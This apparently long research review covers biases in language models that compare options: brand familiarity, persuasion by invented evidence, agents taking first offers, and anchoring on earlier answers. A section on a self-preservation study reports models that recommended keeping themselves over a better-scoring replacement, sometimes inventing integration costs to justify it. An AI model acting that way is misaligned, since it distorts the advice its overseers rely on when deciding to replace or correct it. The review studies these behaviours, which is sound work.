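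An official who always pastes the current supplier's bid first creates a similar link between position and incumbency. If the model favors the first bid, it will lean toward renewal whenever the bids are close. Claude Haiku 4.5 favored the second option when it compared summaries, and a model that did the same with bids would lean toward the challenger in close contests.

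## Do models favor well-known brands and names?

When a prompt lists the options, language models usually rank a name that appeared in their training data above one that did not, though a small difference in price or rating often outweighs the name. Among names in the training data, the more famous ones have no clear advantage. When users ask for suggestions without listing options, models suggest popular brands more often, but they also leave out some very large ones.

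If the city's official asks a model which of two bids to accept, familiarity bias can affect the answer. If the official instead asks which caterers to invite, popularity bias can keep a good local firm from submitting a bid.

### One real brand among nine invented ones

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested familiarity bias with skincare products. They gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten products with the same ingredients, price, rating (4.5 stars) and number of reviews (5,000). Only the names and short neutral descriptions differed. One product in each list came from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names, such as PureGlow Essence. The prompt described the buyer as a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin and asked for one recommendation.

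If names had no effect, the models would have picked the real brand about 10% of the time. They picked it in all 670 valid trials. Chu and Hou repeated the test with Anker charging cables and Duracell batteries, and the models again picked the real brand every time.

A perfect score sounds like a very strong preference, but a preference worth only a few cents could produce it too, because nothing else in the prompt favored any of the products. Chu and Hou therefore measured how much better an invented brand had to be to win. They paired it with the real brand and improved one feature at a time:

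| Feature improved | Invented brand wins when identical | With the smallest advantage | With larger advantages | Estimated advantage needed to win half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 6% | 64% | 75–77% | 0.075 stars |
| Price | 4% | 67% | 79–82% | 7.3% discount |
| Number of reviews | 4% | 80% | 87–90% | 1.6 times as many |

The last column comes from drawing a straight line between the first two results. Judging from the figures, the smallest rating advantage tested was about 0.1 stars, so nobody tested a lead of 0.075, and the true tipping point could be anywhere below 0.1.

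These averages, including the 0.075 stars, also combine very different results from the three models. At the smallest rating advantage, GPT-4o mini chose the invented brand 92% of the time and Gemini 83%, but Claude only 22%. Even at larger rating advantages, Claude never chose it more than 42.5% of the time.

Claude's reluctance is hard to justify from the facts in the prompt, since a name adds almost no evidence about quality when each product has 5,000 reviews. The prompt gave no reason to suspect that the unfamiliar brand had bought its reviews, though a cautious shopper might. But when the invented brand had clearly better specifications overall, the three models together picked the real brand only 3% of the time, so Claude must have picked the invented one in at least about nine trials out of ten.

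### How much of the ranking comes from the name?

In another test with 14,395 valid trials, Chu and Hou had the models rank all ten products while varying one product's name, position and specifications. Specifications accounted for 82.4% of the variation in its rank, position for 6.5% and brand for 1.2%.

The 1.2% figure understates how much the name can matter. Products with excellent specifications came first whatever their name, and those with poor ones came last or nearly last, so the name could barely affect the ranking in two of the three conditions. With middling specifications, the real brand had an average rank of 1.5, about four places out of ten better than an invented brand, which averaged 5.6. A product ranked by chance would average 5.5.

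A variance share depends on how much the experimenter varies everything else. For two similar bids, the middle condition is the better guide.

### Known or famous?

A real brand could beat an invented one because models favor famous names or because they mark down unknown ones. Chu and Hou argue against a general penalty for unknown names because the invented brands needed only a small advantage to win, and because Anker cables were harder to beat than Duracell batteries. The first argument is weak, since the small advantage shows only that the name's effect is small, whatever its cause. The second is better, although cables and batteries differ in more than their leading brands.

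Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, separated familiarity from fame by putting different real names on the same page. They asked four models to rank five product pages for each of 24 shopping questions in Italian. They changed only the names on one page, using those of its true brand, a more popular brand, a less popular brand or an invented one. They also rotated the order of the pages so that position wouldn't favor any version.

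The table shows how many places the page gained under the first name compared with the second. The interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Names compared | Places gained, out of five | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True brand and product over invented ones | 0.44 | 0.23 to 0.69 |
| Less popular real brand over invented brand | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| More popular real brand over less popular real brand | 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.22 |

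Brands benefited from being known, but additional fame had no detectable effect, even though the more popular brand in a typical question got about 240 times as many Google searches in Italy as the less popular one. For hiking shoes, the two brands were Adidas and Meindl.

The last interval includes an advantage of 0.2 places for the more popular brand, as large as the less popular brand's lead over an invented one, so fame may have some effect. A second comparison makes this less likely. In 15 of the questions, both brands sold a suitable product that had its own name, and the researchers added those product names to the page. Each brand then ranked almost 0.3 places above the invented one, and the less popular brand did slightly better than the more popular one.

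A gain of 0.44 places may seem small next to 670 wins out of 670 because the five pages described different products, and real differences in price and features could also affect the ranking. The name still had a larger effect than position, since the page gained 0.27 places when it came first in the prompt instead of last.

A well-known name does not always help a product. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) had two small models choose the top three of five products, with the brand names either shown or hidden. With the OpenAI model, showing the names raised Google Fiber's chance of reaching the top three by 12 percentage points but lowered that of Spectrum, a heavily advertised cable company, by 33 points. The questions were about home internet, often fiber, so the model may have ranked Spectrum lower because it is a cable provider.

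That could be a sensible use of background knowledge, so Chen and Koudas also told the models that the names were random and carried no information. The same product description still reached the OpenAI model's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. With the Google model, the gap was 18 percentage points. The models evidently still apply their associations with a company's name, good or bad, even when the prompt says the name carries no information.

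For the school meals contract, this suggests that a national caterer would have an advantage over a firm the model has never encountered, but probably not over a smaller rival it also knows. An invented name is an imperfect substitute for a real newcomer, because a local caterer might appear on a few web pages in the training text. None of these experiments show how many pages it takes before a model recognizes a name.

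### Invented evidence and better writing

A firm with an unknown name might try to compensate with a better product description. Chu and Hou found that adding one claim could lead models to choose the unknown brand over the known one most of the time. Monaco and colleagues found that rewriting a page had almost no effect, though the two results are easier to reconcile than they seem.

Chu and Hou again paired a real brand with an invented one that had identical specifications, and then added one of five kinds of marketing text to the invented brand's description. The table shows how often the invented brand won:

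| Added text | Claude | GPT-4o mini | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert authority | 55% | 69% | 99% |
| Popularity with other customers | 7% | 69% | 81% |
| Comparison with pricier products | 0% | 34% | 3% |
| Limited supply | 0% | 32% | 1% |
| Warning about what happens without it | 0% | 25% | 2% |

The text in the first row said that dermatologists had helped develop the product and that a peer-reviewed trial with 120 participants had confirmed it worked. The trial never took place. On average across the models, the claim had the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars or a 15% discount.

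Monaco and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rewrite each page in three ways: with a clearer structure, in smoother prose and in a more authoritative tone. They told it not to add or remove facts, and a different model checked the result. On average, the rewrites moved the page up by 0.02 places out of five, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 0.05.

The invented trial gave the models a new reason to choose the product, while the rewrites only reworded the old ones. A real trial would have been a good reason, but the models were wrong to accept evidence they couldn't check. Vague wording had much less effect in Chu and Hou's own experiment, where the invented brand won only 12% to 15% of the time, depending on the model, with the phrase "Formulated with dermatologist input".

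Another difference in design probably exaggerates the contrast. Chu and Hou's products were otherwise identical, so any small difference could decide the outcome, whereas Monaco and colleagues used pages that already differed in substance. Adding an invented trial to one of those pages would show how much it influences models when the options really differ. Results from *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) suggest that it would still have a considerable effect. In that test, some options were better than others, and added claims still led models to the wrong one. References to prestigious institutions lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by up to 32.5%, and sales claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" lowered accuracy by 18.5% to 24.5% across the models.

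Stronger claims do not always work better. Chu and Hou tested claims that cited a Stanford laboratory, a journal article, an award and a 97% recommendation rate. The invented brand's success rate rose to 92.5% with GPT-4o mini but fell from 55% to 9% with Claude. So many honors may have made the claims implausible, but the study tested only three levels of intensity, too few to establish a pattern.

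The advantage also shrinks as more rivals make the same claim. In lists of ten, the real brand's share fell from 100% to 20% when one invented brand claimed a trial. It recovered to 55% when three did, 75% when six did and 94% when all nine did. Once every invented brand made the claim, it no longer distinguished them, and the models mostly recommended the real brand again. Invented brands that made no claim while others did received none of the 1,414 recommendations.

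### Which brands come up unprompted?

When a user names no options, the model has to produce them, from memory or with a web search. Monaco and colleagues tested this case in a separate study. They turned 80 common Italian searches about insurance, travel, fashion and sport into questions, such as which motorbike insurance to choose, and put them to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar. Across the 19,200 answers, 1,176 brands came up repeatedly. The researchers measured each brand's popularity by how often people in Italy searched Google for its name.

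The most popular fifth of these brands appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand, depending on the model. Overall, appearances rose steadily but not steeply with popularity. When the models relied on memory, a brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per 100.

With web search turned on, the figure was practically the same, at 0.89. One reason may be that a model's existing knowledge affects what it searches for. For travel questions, 45% of the most popular brands GPT-5.5 mentioned were already in its first search query, before it had seen any results, compared with 7% of the least popular ones. The overall average also combines opposite changes, since web search made popularity matter more for GPT-5.5's insurance recommendations and less for its travel recommendations.

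Chen and Koudas found that in 46% of cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand that was not in the question, no page it cited contained the name, a sign that the model was drawing on memory. But ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question and cited only about three, so many of those names could have come from pages it read but didn't cite. Monaco and colleagues checked all the pages that the search returned to GPT-5.5 and found 95.5% of the brand names in at least one. They used a larger model and different questions, so their result doesn't contradict the 46% figure, but it does make that figure a poor estimate of how often brands come from memory alone.

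Web search matters much more for companies that models have little information about. Chen and Koudas compared home internet providers with small vendors of software for architects and builders. When ChatGPT cited a third-party page that named a company, its odds of naming that company were about 4 times as high for the internet providers and about 40 times as high for the software vendors. A small caterer's best chance of a mention may be a local news story or an industry directory that the model's search can find.

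A search can also work against a famous brand, because a model's preference for known names has no effect if the search leaves the brand out. Chu and Hou built a simple system that showed the models only the five product descriptions closest in meaning to the user's request. When no rival used marketing claims, the real brand's description never made the top five, so the models never recommended it. Commercial search systems are far more elaborate, and Monaco and colleagues found nothing similar in them.

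Describing the buyer weakened the popularity effect somewhat. Without a description, having ten times as many Google searches was associated with 0.98 more mentions of a brand per 100 answers. That fell to 0.80 for a buyer who wanted to spend as little as possible, and to 0.85 for one with the same background but less concern about price. A third description weakened the effect less, by an amount that could be due to chance. A specific request probably gives the model criteria other than popularity for choosing brands.

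None of this proves that the models treated popular brands unfairly. A brand may attract searches because it is good, cheap or widely available, and the audit had no independent measure of which recommendations were best. The experiment with changed names is stronger evidence of bias because the product stayed the same.

### Why did another audit find so little popularity bias?

*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) reported "very limited evidence" of popularity bias. The researchers asked six models for up to five brands of cordless drills, hiking jackets, coffee makers, cat food or boat cruises, and repeated each request 40 times. The models never mentioned L.L.Bean or Eddie Bauer for jackets, Craftsman or Black+Decker for drills, or Braun or Philips for coffee makers. For drills and jackets, they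 favored premium brands such as Milwaukee and Arc'teryx.

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "popular". Malthouse and colleagues measured popularity with a consumer survey of how readily brands come to mind. In most categories, the survey scores were only weakly related to the models' recommendations. Disney, for example, scored far above Viking as a cruise line, but the models recommended Viking prominently and Disney almost never.

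The same study also had data on Google searches, the measure Monaco and colleagues used, and on that measure the two studies agree. Search interest was the strongest predictor of how prominently the models recommended a brand, with a correlation of 0.63. Malthouse and colleagues counted searches that combined the brand with the product, which helps explain the omissions. L.L.Bean is famous, but people looking for a technical hiking jacket may search for other names. Being well known for the specific product seems to matter more than being well known in general.

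The two audits also started from different lists. Monaco and colleagues included only brands that at least one model had mentioned five times or more, so their data can show how mentions are divided among those brands, but not how many established companies the models left out. Malthouse and colleagues drew most of their list from market research, so they could count the companies that were missing from the models' answers.

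The models sometimes left out brands that they named when prompted differently. When Malthouse and colleagues described a buyer's needs, such as those of a weekend hobbyist who wants a drill for home projects, Craftsman went from no mentions to appearing in 35% of the lists, while L.L.Bean reached only 5%. When the prompts borrowed language from the brands' marketing, Craftsman appeared in 81% of the lists and L.L.Bean in 89%. Buyers would rarely phrase a request that way, so the answers they get can omit a brand even when the model has information about it.

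An audit's results also depend on whether it counts every brand in an answer or only the model's final choice. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, and separately to recommend some and then pick one. The most common answer differed between the two prompts in 26 categories. When asked to name a running shoe brand, the models mostly said Nike, but when asked to recommend some and pick one, they most often picked Brooks. The top answer also changed from Chrome to Firefox, from Walmart to Aldi, and from Delta to Singapore Airlines.

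The famous brands still appeared in most answers. The brand that a model named first when simply asked for one was in its list of recommendations 83% of the time, but was its final pick only 31% of the time. A random choice from a typical list of four brands would have picked it about as often. An audit that counts mentions, as Monaco and colleagues' did, will therefore show more popularity bias than one that counts final picks.

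The replacements were still brands that many shoppers would recognize. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), an audit of more than 37,000 runs, found that brands fell into two groups instead of along a smooth gradient. Models with access to search could readily recommend brands in the top levels of prominence but hardly ever recommended those in the bottom levels. This fits the results with changed names. A brand has to be known to be considered, and more fame beyond that helps much less. An official who asks for a list of caterers to invite may get a sensible mixture of large and specialist firms but miss every company that operates in only one city.

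### Do models favor brands from their home country?

American models tend to favor American brands, but so does a Chinese model, which suggests that the cause is something other than bias toward the developer's country. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) introduced ChoiceEval, a test with 2,070 questions on ten topics, in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*. They used GPT-4o to write questions for different kinds of buyers, such as people on a tight budget or concerned about the environment. In March 2025 they put the questions, in English and from Sweden, to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

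The models' top recommendations hardly changed with the buyer. On average, each model included its most frequent recommendation for a topic in 70% to 76% of its answers. For electric cars, each of the three models named Tesla about 90% of the time.

Rienecker and colleagues then compared how often American, European and Asian names appeared in the top five. The table converts their results into the number of American recommendations for each Asian one, so a value of 1 means an equal number:

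| Topic | Gemini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel chains | 12.7 | 11.1 | 6.4 |
| Running shoes | 6.8 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| Electric cars | 4.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Laptops | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Smartphones | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

DeepSeek significantly favored American names over Asian ones in six of the eight topics that the researchers compared this way. For running shoes, it favored American names more strongly than the two American models, Gemini and GPT-4o, did. The main exception was weekend trips, for which DeepSeek recommended European cities nearly three times as often as American ones, while the American models strongly favored American cities. Rienecker and colleagues write that the ratios for the American models approach or exceed 7 to 1 in all comparisons, but their figures include several much lower ratios.

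American brands don't dominate the running shoe market, so market share doesn't justify a lean toward them. The researchers' list of the ten largest companies has four American, three European and three Asian ones. Their comparison for weekend trips is less convincing, because it uses the cities with the most international visitors, most of them in Asia, while people usually spend a weekend fairly close to home. A model that receives a question in English, with no location, may answer as if the user were American, which would be reasonable for many users but not for someone in Stockholm.

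*Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (2024) found that models associated global brands with positive qualities and local brands with negative ones. There is also some evidence of true home-country preference. In *Your LLM Has a Passport* (2026), cited by Monaco and colleagues, models from the United States, Europe and China each leaned toward brands from their own region when ranking products. Stating the shopper's location could change those rankings, so at least part of the preference seems to come from models' assumptions about location when the prompt doesn't give one.

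## Do models acting as agents stay with the first offer or their own earlier choice?

Models acting as agents often stay with the first offer or their own earlier choice, but not always. In one simulated market, shopping agents accepted the first offer to arrive in 60% to 100% of cases. In other experiments, models changed an answer less often when they could see it was their own, and search agents kept following a dead end. Yet models also abandon answers too readily when someone disagrees, and in a group game they changed their guesses far more often than people did.

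An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions, such as searching, sending messages and paying, instead of only answering a question. The city's official could have an agent invite caterers, question them, collect their offers and accept one. The agent might favor whichever caterer replied first, or whichever it had already recommended, even if it would compare two finished bids fairly. The first reply may come from an incumbent that already knows the city's requirements or from a challenger with faster software.

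### The first proposal to arrive

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market for Microsoft in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for restaurants or contractors. One customer wants crispy flautas, outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches a directory, asks businesses about their menus and amenities, and receives formal proposals that list items and prices. It buys by paying for a proposal. Its instructions are to find a business that meets every requirement at the lowest price, and the researchers score the result as follows:

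benefit = value of the order × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The value is twice the average price of the items. A customer who pays $10 when the value is $20 gains $10 if the restaurant meets every requirement, but loses $10 if it lacks the live music they required.

The order of the search results made little difference to the stronger models. When a search returned three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. The much smaller Qwen3-4B chose the third business 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors. This may not hold for other shopping tasks, since *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that shopping agents strongly favored products they saw first.

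The order in which proposals arrived mattered far more. First proposals won 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, while second and third proposals often won 0% to 7%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1's choices varied most in the contractor market, but it still took the first proposal 60% of the time there and the third 13%.

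Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, which overstates the result. GPT-4.1's advantage for contractors was only 4.5-fold, and the ratios compare first proposals with third ones, not quick, poor offers with slower, better ones.

### Is taking the first offer a mistake?

That depends on how much another offer is likely to save and what it costs to wait for one. Suppose caterers' prices are spread evenly between $3.60 and $4.40 per meal, and the first offer stays open while the agent asks for one more. On average, the extra offer saves:

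expected saving = (first price − lowest price)² ÷ (2 × (highest price − lowest price))

If the first offer is $4.00, the expected saving is 0.40² ÷ 1.60, or 10 cents per meal. Someone buying a single lunch can sensibly take the first offer, but on a contract for 100,000 meals the expected saving comes to $10,000, and an agent that doesn't wait wastes the city's money.

The score in Bansal and colleagues' market doesn't penalize agents for time or messages, so looking at the other proposals before paying could only help, provided the first offer stays open. But the businesses in the search-order test were identical. If the businesses in the proposal test were identical too, customers lost nothing by taking the first proposal, and the result doesn't show that agents would have rejected a better one that came later. A tester could find out by lowering the price of the third proposal in steps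 until the agent chooses it.

Other results from the same market are mixed. When the search returned the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better for their customers than a random choice among businesses that met every requirement. If cheap businesses didn't reply faster than expensive ones, an agent that took the first suitable proposal would do about as well as that random choice. These two models must therefore have used prices somehow, perhaps by comparing them in messages before any formal proposal arrived.

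When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason as little as possible) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early proposals. If so, accepting early proposals harmed customers, but this is only a hypothesis. Most models contacted few businesses no matter how many they saw, so the loss may have come from contacting the wrong ones.

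An agent may choose the first offer because it stops before seeing the alternatives, or because it reads them all and still prefers the first. A market could separate these explanations by delivering all the proposals at the same moment. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, found evidence of both problems in a different task. They asked ten models questions about invented people and events. The first search returned one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one that was irrelevant. Each agent had three actions, enough to search once and open both relevant documents.

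Putting the wrong document ahead of the right one made nine of the ten models give the wrong answer more often, by 8 to 66 percentage points. The tenth had too many missing responses to tell whether order affected it. When the prompt contained all the evidence in full and the models didn't have to search, order had a detectable effect on only one of the ten.

Claude Opus 5's mistakes seem to come from stopping before it opens the right document. When the wrong document came first, it never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it also opened the right one, but it gave the wrong answer in 43% of the 142 trials where it didn't. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66% of trials even after opening the right document. So an official can't assume that an agent has considered every bid fairly just because it has opened them all.

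Later work on trading agents is related to the first-proposal result but does not repeat the test. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a selling agent with three possible buyers, whose opening bids of $9.00 to $10.50 gave little indication of their budgets. Before extra training in bargaining, the agent dealt only with the $10.50 bidder, who could pay up to $25.40, and never approached a buyer who could pay $40.11. After training, it first quoted its list price to all three. This is a single example, and the agent followed the highest bid, not the earliest. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer in a trading session influenced later offers from both buyers and sellers. A caterer that replies first might therefore affect the price the city pays even if it doesn't win.

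### Seeing an earlier answer

An agent's own earlier choice can also become the status quo. Suppose an agent recommends keeping the current caterer in March, and a competitor offers a lower price in April. The March recommendation is still in the conversation and may affect how the agent treats the new price.

Researchers can measure this effect by hiding a model's earlier answer from it, which they can't do with a person. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google DeepMind, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second message gave them advice from another model, stated that model's supposed accuracy and asked for a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. In half the prompts the model could see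 its first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it.

Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see the first one and 13.1% when it could. With the answer visible and no advice, it never changed. GPT-4o behaved similarly without advice, changing 35.2% of its hidden answers and 0.7% of its visible ones. The table shows what happened when the advice disagreed:

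| Model | Changed a hidden answer | Changed a visible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 84% |
| o1-preview | 82% | 36% |

Simple copying doesn't explain the effect. When the researchers replaced Gemma's first answer with a wrong one in an easy task about even numbers, Gemma corrected it about three quarters of the time, so it was evidently still processing the question.

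The effect disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. Gemma then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones, a difference that chance could explain. They conclude that the model favors an answer because it gave that answer itself. That is the most natural reading, but the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which could have reduced the answer's influence regardless of its source.

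Sticking with a visible answer is not always harmful, because the models overreacted to disagreement. Suppose a model is 75% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By the rules of probability, its confidence should fall to:

(0.75 × 0.30) ÷ (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 56%

It should therefore keep its answer. When Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, on average. In this example, a change that large would lower the model's confidence from 75% to about 27%, and it would switch answers. Advice that agreed with Gemma's answer moved its confidence by about the right amount.

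Showing Gemma its first answer partly corrected this mistake. After opposing advice, its confidence in that answer was on average 30 percentage points too low when the answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in these averages. When Gemma received no advice, seeing the answer made it overconfident by 21 points.

If recommendations work like these factual questions, the March recommendation would make the agent slower to respond to the challenger's lower price and harder to sway with a weak objection. If the agent had recommended the challenger in March, the same tendency would work against the incumbent.

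### Continuing down a dead end

An agent may also stay with an approach that isn't working. To test this, Xiao and Yu asked agents, for example, which organization was founded by the curator of the Norwick Trials, an invented event. One trail of documents led from the event to the curator and then to the answer. Another led from the event to its organizing committee and then to an unrelated company.

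The researchers gave each agent a record of ten earlier searches along the wrong trail, then let it take up to 12 actions of its own. For comparison, they also gave it an equally long record of searches about irrelevant documents. They counted the agent as changing direction if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the useful trail.

The table shows how much less often agents changed direction after the dead-end record than after the irrelevant one:

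| Model | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0 |
| GLM-5 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-Next | 63.5 |

Qwen3-Next found the useful trail in every trial with no record, in 87% of trials after the irrelevant record, and in only 23.5% after the dead-end record. The other eight models changed direction in at least 82% of trials even after the dead-end record.

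Xiao and Yu call this a sunk cost effect, after people's tendency to continue something because they have already invested in it. But the agents may have been following what looked like a promising lead. The dead-end searches were about the event in the question, and their record didn't show that they had failed. The irrelevant record contained no leads, so the obvious next step was to start afresh.

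Another comparison supports this explanation. Xiao and Yu described the same searches either as the agent's own work or as a previous assistant's notes, and found no detectable difference in any model, whereas in people the sunk cost effect is tied to personal responsibility for the earlier decision. The result also differs from that of the latitude experiment, where it mattered whose answer the model saw. But the two experiments used different models, and a list of searches doesn't commit an agent to a conclusion the way an answer does.

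Notes from another source can also influence the city's agent. If a previous assistant spent a week working out how to extend the current caterer's contract, an agent that takes over the file may pursue the extension without considering whether the city should invite other bids.

### Recommending a replacement

Of these experiments, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing an incumbent with a challenger. It tested 23 models on 1,000 scenarios in which a company is considering replacing one AI system with another. Each scenario lists both systems' scores on three to five standard tests. The new system's average score is higher by up to 5 percentage points.

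Every model judged each scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. A model that decides by the scores should recommend the same system both times. Migliarini and colleagues counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when playing it but installing the new one when playing that instead. They call this self-preservation, without implying that the models have experiences.

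The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for Grok 4 Fast (without reasoning), and it was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. Random answers would give 25%. Newer models were not reliably better, since the rate was 20.3% for GPT-5.1 and 61.3% for GPT-5.2. The inconsistency was most common when the two systems had similar scores. In these cases, models playing the system in use often cited integration costs or proven reliability, which the prompt had not mentioned, but dismissed such concerns when playing the replacement.

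Reasoning before answering lowered the rate. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 85.6% to 41.6%. The rate was 33.2% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, compared with 76.6% for the ordinary version. For gpt-oss-20b, it was 69.8% with little reasoning and 37.9% with a lot.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did less well than its low rate suggests, because in 23.7% of scenarios it made the opposite mistake, recommending the new system when it played the role of the old one and the old system when it played the new one. In a test with real products and their published scores, it agreed to let nearly any challenger replace it, including GPT-5, which had a lower score on a test of graduate-level science. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more selective, endorsing its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although both had better scores than it did. A company should discount its current AI system's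 advice on whether to buy another vendor's.

However, these rates don't measure a preference for incumbents, because a model with a high rate favors the incumbent in one role and the challenger in the other. The city's official asks a model that is neither of the caterers, so the most relevant evidence is a control in which the model judged the same scenarios with no assigned role and the prompt described both systems as belonging to someone else.

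Migliarini and colleagues report how often the outsider agreed with each of the two roles. For four of the models, their figures also allow an estimate of how often the outsider recommended the new system, accurate to within about 5 percentage points:

| Model | Recommended the new system when playing it | As an outsider (estimate) | When playing the old system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, ordinary version | 99% | 87% | 23% |
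| gpt-oss-20b | 96% | 81% | 42% |
| Mistral Nemo | 95% | 76% | 20% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 97% | 74% | 64% |

As outsiders, the models did not strongly favor the old system and recommended replacing it in most scenarios. They recommended keeping it in about 13% to 26%, mainly when the new system was only slightly better. The gap was less than 2 points in about half of the scenarios, so even in those, the models must have recommended the new system about half the time or more.

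The outsider's reluctance could even be ordinary caution. Replacing software takes work, and a company could reasonably decline to do it for a gain of 0.3 points, even if the prompt gives no figure for the cost. Migliarini and colleagues treat the reluctance as rational for this reason. But they never moved the "in use" label to the better system or removed it, so their control, unlike the experiments with the words "current supplier", can't show how much of the reluctance came from the label. A tester could present the same scores with neither system in use. If the outsider then always chose the higher scorer, the cases in which it had kept the old system would show how much weight it gave to incumbency.

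### When models change too much

In a number game that rewards some players for keeping the same guess, models kept changing theirs. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared groups of 2 to 17 models with human groups of the same sizes from an earlier experiment. Each player submits a number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The players can't communicate or see one another's guesses. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low, and in some games by how much.

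When the total is wrong, somebody has to change their guess, but if everyone does, the group can overshoot. Some people dealt with this by keeping the same guess for a whole game, which left fewer players to coordinate. In games that gave the size of the error, 4% of people did so in the smallest groups and 19% in the largest. None of the model players did. The model groups also overcorrected. If the total was 10 too high, human groups typically lowered it by about 8 and model groups by about 14.

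This switching often slowed the models down, but not always. When told the size of the error, groups of two or three people needed 4.3 rounds on average, fewer than any of the models. When told only its direction, they needed 9.3, while DeepSeek-V3.1 needed 6.7. The main comparison covered DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all from 2025 or earlier.

Differences in feedback may explain why models stayed too long in some experiments and switched too often in this one. In the number game, players learned each round that the total was wrong. Models in the latitude experiment likewise received opposing advice, a sign that they were probably wrong, and overreacted to it. The shopping agents, however, had no sign that the first proposal was poor, and the search agents had none that their line of search was unproductive. This explanation is a conjecture because the experiments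 used different models and tasks. Players in the number game also had to give a new number every round, which may itself have encouraged them to change their choice.

Training can greatly change how often a model sticks with its own earlier choice. Maini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B, which almost never repeated a guess, by rewarding it for repeating one when it gave a coherent reason. By the end of training, it repeated its guess almost every time. Versions from the middle of training, which sometimes repeated a guess and sometimes changed it, often solved more games than versions that almost never or almost always repeated one.

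## What causes these preferences?

The four tendencies seem to have different causes. Position bias is the best understood. The way models process text gives earlier text an advantage, which training can strengthen or reverse. The other three probably come largely from human writing and ratings, but most of the evidence is indirect.

### Reading from left to right

A language model processes a prompt in a stack of layers. A list of numbers represents each token, and each layer updates that list by mixing in information from other tokens, a step called attention. In most language models, attention updates a token using only that token and the ones before it.

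Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, worked out what this rule does over many layers. Suppose a prompt has only three tokens, one for each of two bids and one for the question that follows them, and each token spreads its attention evenly over everything it can reach. The first bid can reach only itself. The second bid becomes half first bid and half itself, and the question becomes a third of each. In the next layer, the question again draws equally on all three, but the other two tokens now contain some of the first bid. The first bid's share of the question is therefore 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 1/3), or 61%. The model starts its answer from this last token, which has the following makeup:

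| Layers | First bid | Second bid | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

Wu and colleagues prove that the first token's share of influence approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text means. The proof covers networks that consist only of attention. Real models have other components, so the second bid still affects the answer, but the first can affect it through more routes.

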